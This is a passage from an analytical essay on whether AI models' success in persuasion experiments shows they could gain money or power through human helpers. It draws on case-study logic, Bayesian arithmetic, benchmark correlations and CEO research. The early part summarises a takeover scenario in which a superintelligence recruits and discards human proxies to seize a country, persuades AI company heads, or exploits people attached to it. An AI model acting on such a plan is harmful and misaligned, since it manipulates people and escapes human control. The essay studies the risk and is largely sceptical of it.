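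*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that people will help AI systems even when they get nothing real in return. It cites people with "AI psychosis", some of whom have damaged their lives serving a chatbot's ideas and gained only a feeling of importance. The post concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average but predicts that smarter models will sway a wider range of people. It also argues that a superintelligence could start by persuading the heads of AI companies.

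The post mainly argues that a superintelligence could help a human proxy seize a whole country, because people have done so before. Without knowing in advance who would succeed, the AI could back a "portfolio" of ambitious people, drop the ones who fail and put more effort into those who make progress. It could also wait for an opportunity like the war that allowed Lenin to take power after years of failure.

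Using more proxies raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But their chances would hardly be independent, because the exposure of one plot would put people on guard against the rest. The friend whose objection prompted the post similarly argued that societies adapt to new tricks in a way that software does not.

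History also shows only that some people have taken power for themselves. Once a proxy controls an army, he may decide he no longer needs his adviser. The post suggests that modern surveillance would help future dictators keep their subordinates in line, and an AI might watch its proxies the same way. But it would need surveillance that the proxies couldn't switch off, which is already a good deal of power.

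A comment on the post describes a less ambitious scenario, closer to the GPT-4o campaign, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI and work together through it, perhaps on their own initiative. These supporters would do most of the planning, so the AI wouldn't need to be a brilliant strategist. But the commenter adds that the young professionals who would be most useful for this seem unusually resistant to becoming attached in this way.

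Recruitment can therefore supply many of the missing steps, but it supports the inference only if an AI that persuades well can also choose, direct and keep the right helpers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* can assume this because it is about a superintelligence. Whether existing models can do this is an open question. The experiments on persuasion don't answer it, because the researchers found the participants, chose the goal and paid everyone who took part.

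## What success in an easy case shows about harder ones

Few studies directly test whether AI can choose, direct and keep human helpers, so people often reason from what models already do well, such as winning arguments. The objection's third premise is that success at a task with no further steps is weak evidence of success at a task that has them. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the success was.

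### Most-likely and least-likely cases

Political scientists often have only one or two cases to study, such as a single revolution, and have often debated when one case can support a general claim. In the 1970s, Harry Eckstein proposed choosing a case where a theory is either especially likely to hold (a most-likely case) or especially unlikely to hold (a least-likely case). A theory gains strong support if it holds in a least-likely case and is seriously weakened if it fails in a most-likely one. *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* (Rapport, 2015) describes Eckstein's view that the least-likely, or hard, cases are especially suited to confirming a theory and the most-likely, or easy, cases to disconfirming it.

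One of Eckstein's examples was Robert Michels's study of European socialist parties before the First World War. Michels believed that a small group of leaders ends up running any large organisation. Parties devoted to democracy seemed the least likely to fit this theory, so the theory looked much stronger when he found that small groups ran them too. He would have learned almost nothing from finding the same in an army.

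Conversation looks like one of the settings where models are most likely to be able to turn knowledge from text into power. A persuader in a chat needs nobody's permission and sees the other person's reaction in the next message. The text that models learn from is also full of arguments. If a model trained on this text couldn't change a stranger's mind, we would hardly expect it to win a post in a political party.

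### The example in numbers

Rapport used Bayesian reasoning, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, to explain why easy and hard cases differ. The same method works here, with purely illustrative numbers.

Suppose we start by giving a 20% chance to the hypothesis that a model can gain power by mediated routes. Suppose also that models would be persuasive in chat in 95% of the worlds where the hypothesis is true and in 80% of the worlds where it is false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 200, and models persuade in 190 of those. It is false in 800, and models persuade in 640 of those. So models persuade in 830 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 190 of them, or about 23%.

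Models fail to persuade in the other 170 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 10 of these, or about 6%. Seeing models persuade therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis by three points, while seeing them fail would have lowered it by 14.

A higher starting probability makes little difference. Someone who began at 50% would move only to 54%, because success is just 1.19 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (0.95 divided by 0.80). Lowering the 80% chance of success if the hypothesis is false changes the result much more.

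| Chance that models persuade in chat even if they can't gain power by mediated routes | Probability of the hypothesis after success in chat | Probability after failure in chat |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 25% | 49% | 2% |
| 5% | 83% | 1% |

In the top row, persuasion in chat is equally likely whether or not a model could gain power by longer routes, so it is no evidence either way. In the bottom row, a model that couldn't gain power by those routes would almost never be persuasive, so persuasion is excellent evidence that it could. People who accept the inference from persuasion to power and people who reject it can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about which row describes the world. Their dispute over the third premise is about how likely a model would be to persuade people in chat if it couldn't gain power by longer routes.

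### How surprising was AI persuasion?

The figure should reflect what people had reason to expect beforehand, because a case can look easy once we know how it turned out. Altman's 2023 forecast implies a high figure, since he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The argument that evolution has already made humans very good at persuading one another implies a lower figure, because it suggests that superhuman persuasion would be hard to achieve.

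Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it did poorly at a longer route, losing money when it ran Anthropic's office shop. One model isn't enough to estimate a percentage, and its successors ran the shop better. But the combination of persuading well and running a shop badly clearly isn't rare enough to fit the bottom row of the table.

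The figure also depends on how we describe the success. Changing some people's minds is less surprising than beating champion debaters. Suppose a win over champions had a 60% chance if the hypothesis were true and a 30% chance if it were false. Seeing one would then raise the hypothesis's probability from 20% to 33%. However, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at about their speed and length. A model could easily write fast without being able to run a payroll, so its lead over the debaters may not deserve much more weight than its success in changing some people's minds.

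This last point depends on knowing how the models persuaded people. According to a blog post by the political scientist Rohlfing, his colleagues Beach and Pedersen argue that most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense in research that traces mechanisms. Here, at least, the two approaches work together, because learning about the mechanism helps us judge how easy the case was. The evidence that models persuade largely by supplying many facts quickly is a reason to keep the figure high.

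### One ability or many

The best argument for a lower figure is that one general ability may underlie many skills. If so, whatever made models persuasive would also have made them better at business and politics, and they would be unlikely to be good at persuasion alone.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives one reason to expect this. He argues that most persuasion works by showing people that an action is in their interest, which is easiest when it is true. A persuader is then rather like a financial market maker, who profits by offering to buy from people who want to sell and sell to people who want to buy. A very intelligent AI could find actions that benefit both itself and the other person, then present honest evidence for them. That is close to what a good business does, so if Binder is right, skill at this kind of persuasion would be good evidence of skill at business.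 But the persuasion experiments barely test it, because the researchers usually chose the position in advance and participants gained little by agreeing with it.

Test scores provide more systematic evidence. Across 17 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too.

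Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated benchmarks like the parts of a human intelligence test. People who do well on one part of such a test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call this tendency general intelligence. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive across 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for about half of the variation between models, more than any other combination. Its weights are positive on all the main benchmarks. The article calls this general capability and offers two explanations, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent"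 world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things.

The difference matters a great deal for the third premise. In a deep world, whatever made models persuasive would also tend to make them good at other things. In a contingent world, we could infer little from their success at persuasion about skills they had not been trained in.

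Epoch AI's evidence slightly favours the contingent world. A second combination of scores, only borderline significant, separated Claude models from the rest. It put the largest positive weights on benchmarks of agents doing office work, using a computer and running a factory in a video game, and negative weights on vision and difficult mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers it stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on training for particular industries, although such training might also carry over to other tasks.

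The office and factory benchmarks look more like mediated routes than a physics exam does. They stand out in the second combination but are not among the main benchmarks in the first, which is a small problem for the argument from general ability.

The correlations between benchmarks also exaggerate how closely the abilities are connected. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any comparison that includes very old models will produce high correlations. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, although neither affects the other.

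Epoch AI's analysis of general capability names no benchmark that tests persuasion. The nine benchmarks that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced for June covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics, but not persuasion. In its analysis, Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation by checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability. Persuasion would be a good candidate if developers haven't trained their models for it.

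The evidence so far on persuasion doesn't fit the deep world very well. Among commercial models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, and the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. If skill at changing opinions doesn't reliably carry over to getting signatures, it seems optimistic to expect that skill to carry over to running a warehouse. Both results come from small numbers of models or groups, though, so a moderate link could exist in either case.

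A perfect correlation between persuasiveness and business skill would mean that the most persuasive model was also the best at business, the second most persuasive was second best, and so on. Even then, all the models could be bad at business. To judge whether a model could make money or win office, we would need to know how good the best one was at those things, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Which chief executives succeed

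There is some direct evidence on whether persuasive people also tend to succeed at running companies. In *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012) studied 316 candidates for chief executive at companies that private equity investors had bought or were considering buying. A consulting firm interviewed each candidate for four hours about their career since childhood and graded them on 30 characteristics. The researchers then found out, where they could, how well those who got or kept the job had done.

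Candidates with a high grade on one characteristic tended to have high grades on the others, which Kaplan and colleagues interpreted as general ability. After allowing for this, they found that the main difference was between candidates with what they call interpersonal skills (listening, teamwork and treating people with respect) and those with execution skills (being fast, aggressive and persistent).

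In buyouts, where investors take over a fairly mature company, chief executives with greater general ability and stronger execution skills were more likely to succeed. When investors judged the outcome, a chief executive one standard deviation higher in general ability was about 28 percentage points more likely to succeed. For execution skills, the increase was between 13 and 36 points, depending on how the researchers measured success and what else they controlled for. Interpersonal skills had no reliable connection with success in buyouts. In younger companies funded by venture capital, they were associated with somewhat worse results, and neither general ability nor execution skills had a reliable connection with success.

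The interpersonal skills in the study did not include persuasion, so this result does not show that persuasive people make no better chief executives. The interviewers graded persuasion separately, as the ability to convince others to take a course of action even if they had opposed it at first. Persuasive candidates tended to score well overall, with a correlation of about 0.55 between persuasion and general ability. We would expect this if one ability lay behind many skills, although a persuasive candidate might also have talked the interviewer into higher grades for everything else.

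However, persuasion was not reliably linked to success. Among the 32 buyout executives whose success was judged by their investors, those graded one step higher for efficiency were 21 percentage points more likely to succeed, and those graded one step higher for being proactive were 43 points more likely. Executives graded one step higher for persuasion were no more or less likely to succeed. On broader measures of success, which covered more executives, the difference for persuasion was 5 to 8 points, which could easily be chance.

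These samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The candidates had also already convinced somebody to consider them for a top job, so the study probably left out very unpersuasive people. The results therefore suggest only that being more persuasive adds little to success in running a company among people who are already fairly persuasive. Current AI models may be in a similar position, with plenty of persuasive skill and mixed results in business.

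Winning a job is different from doing it well. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen examined about 2,600 candidates for senior posts. Candidates for chief executive were more charismatic than candidates for chief financial officer, and the researchers counted persuasion as part of charisma. Candidates with better interpersonal skills were more likely to get the job. The researchers suggest that boards give these skills too much weight, since their earlier study found that execution predicted success.

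So social skills may help people gain office more than they help them use it. This supports the inference from persuasion to power more than the results on company performance do, because holding office was one of the routes in question. But charisma seems to have become less important. Using 4,939 assessments from 2000 to 2019, Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024) found in *Have CEOs Changed?* that newly hired chief executives were less charismatic and more analytical after the financial crisis than before it. Their interpersonal skills did not increase, despite a widespread belief that companies now want those skills more.

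The studies of people are also limited as evidence about machines. They show which differences between candidates mattered, but they can't detect the importance of abilities that all the candidates shared, such as remembering last week's meeting without notes or signing a contract. A persuasive person usually has these abilities too, so we can reasonably infer more from persuasion in a person than in a language model.

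### When the world doesn't match the laboratory

Tadepalli instead uses persuasion to check whether laboratory results can be trusted for tasks that are hard to score. Models do far better in persuasion experiments than in elections and influence operations, and he thinks we should expect a similar gap in other hard-to-score tasks, such as AI research.

This argument requires only that studies of other fuzzy tasks mislead us in a similar way, not that persuasion uses the same skills as business or politics. Tadepalli gives several reasons why studies make persuasion easy. People who sign up for an experiment may not hold their views very strongly, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. The AI can also write long, coherent paragraphs that participants are likely to read.

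Results also vary a good deal among laboratory studies. A 2025 meta-analysis that Tadepalli cites pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. Most of the variation between studies came from the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. A score on a fuzzy task therefore depends partly on the test, so applying it to a different situation is risky.

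A failure to persuade people outside the laboratory would be weaker evidence than Eckstein's logic might suggest. Failure in an easy case should lower the probability in the example from 20% to 6%, but persuading voters who never asked for a conversation isn't an easy case. A model might be able to gain money or office and still fail to interest distracted people in economic policy. Linch also thinks that experiments and real-world use may not have brought out everything the latest models can do, so the lack of visible effects may partly mean that few people have used them well.

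Suppose we therefore give a visible effect on the world by late 2026 only a 50% chance if models can gain power by mediated routes, and a 5% chance if they can't. Seeing no such effect would lower the probability that they can from 20% to about 12%. Someone who had already raised it to 23% because of the chat experiments, and who treated the two results as independent evidence, would end up at about 14%. With these invented numbers, the whole record on persuasion leaves the hypothesis slightly less likely than it was at the start.

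A shortfall in persuasion may not predict an equally large one elsewhere, because political persuasion is unusual outside the laboratory too. The people a campaign wants to reach have little to gain by listening, and its opponents compete for their attention. Neither problem arises in most scientific research, which is one of the areas Tadepalli has in mind. An AI researcher can run an experiment on a computer without having to win anyone's attention. It might still choose bad experiments, but the midterm elections are poor evidence that it would.

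However, researchers have to simplify a fuzzy task to turn it into a test, and they often leave out the parts that are hardest to arrange or score. In the persuasion experiments they supplied an audience, and in the simulated shops they supplied a bank account and a steady flow of customers. A model will probably do somewhat worse outside such a test, by an amount that depends on what the researchers supplied.

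The other party's reasons for paying attention are therefore especially important for the routes to power. A landlord with an empty warehouse will read a stranger's enquiry because he wants the rent. An investor with hundreds of proposals to read, or a party member who receives messages from every candidate, has less reason to pay attention, much like the voters who ignored the chatbots' texts. So the weak election results are a better guide to how an AI would do with investors and party members than with the landlord.
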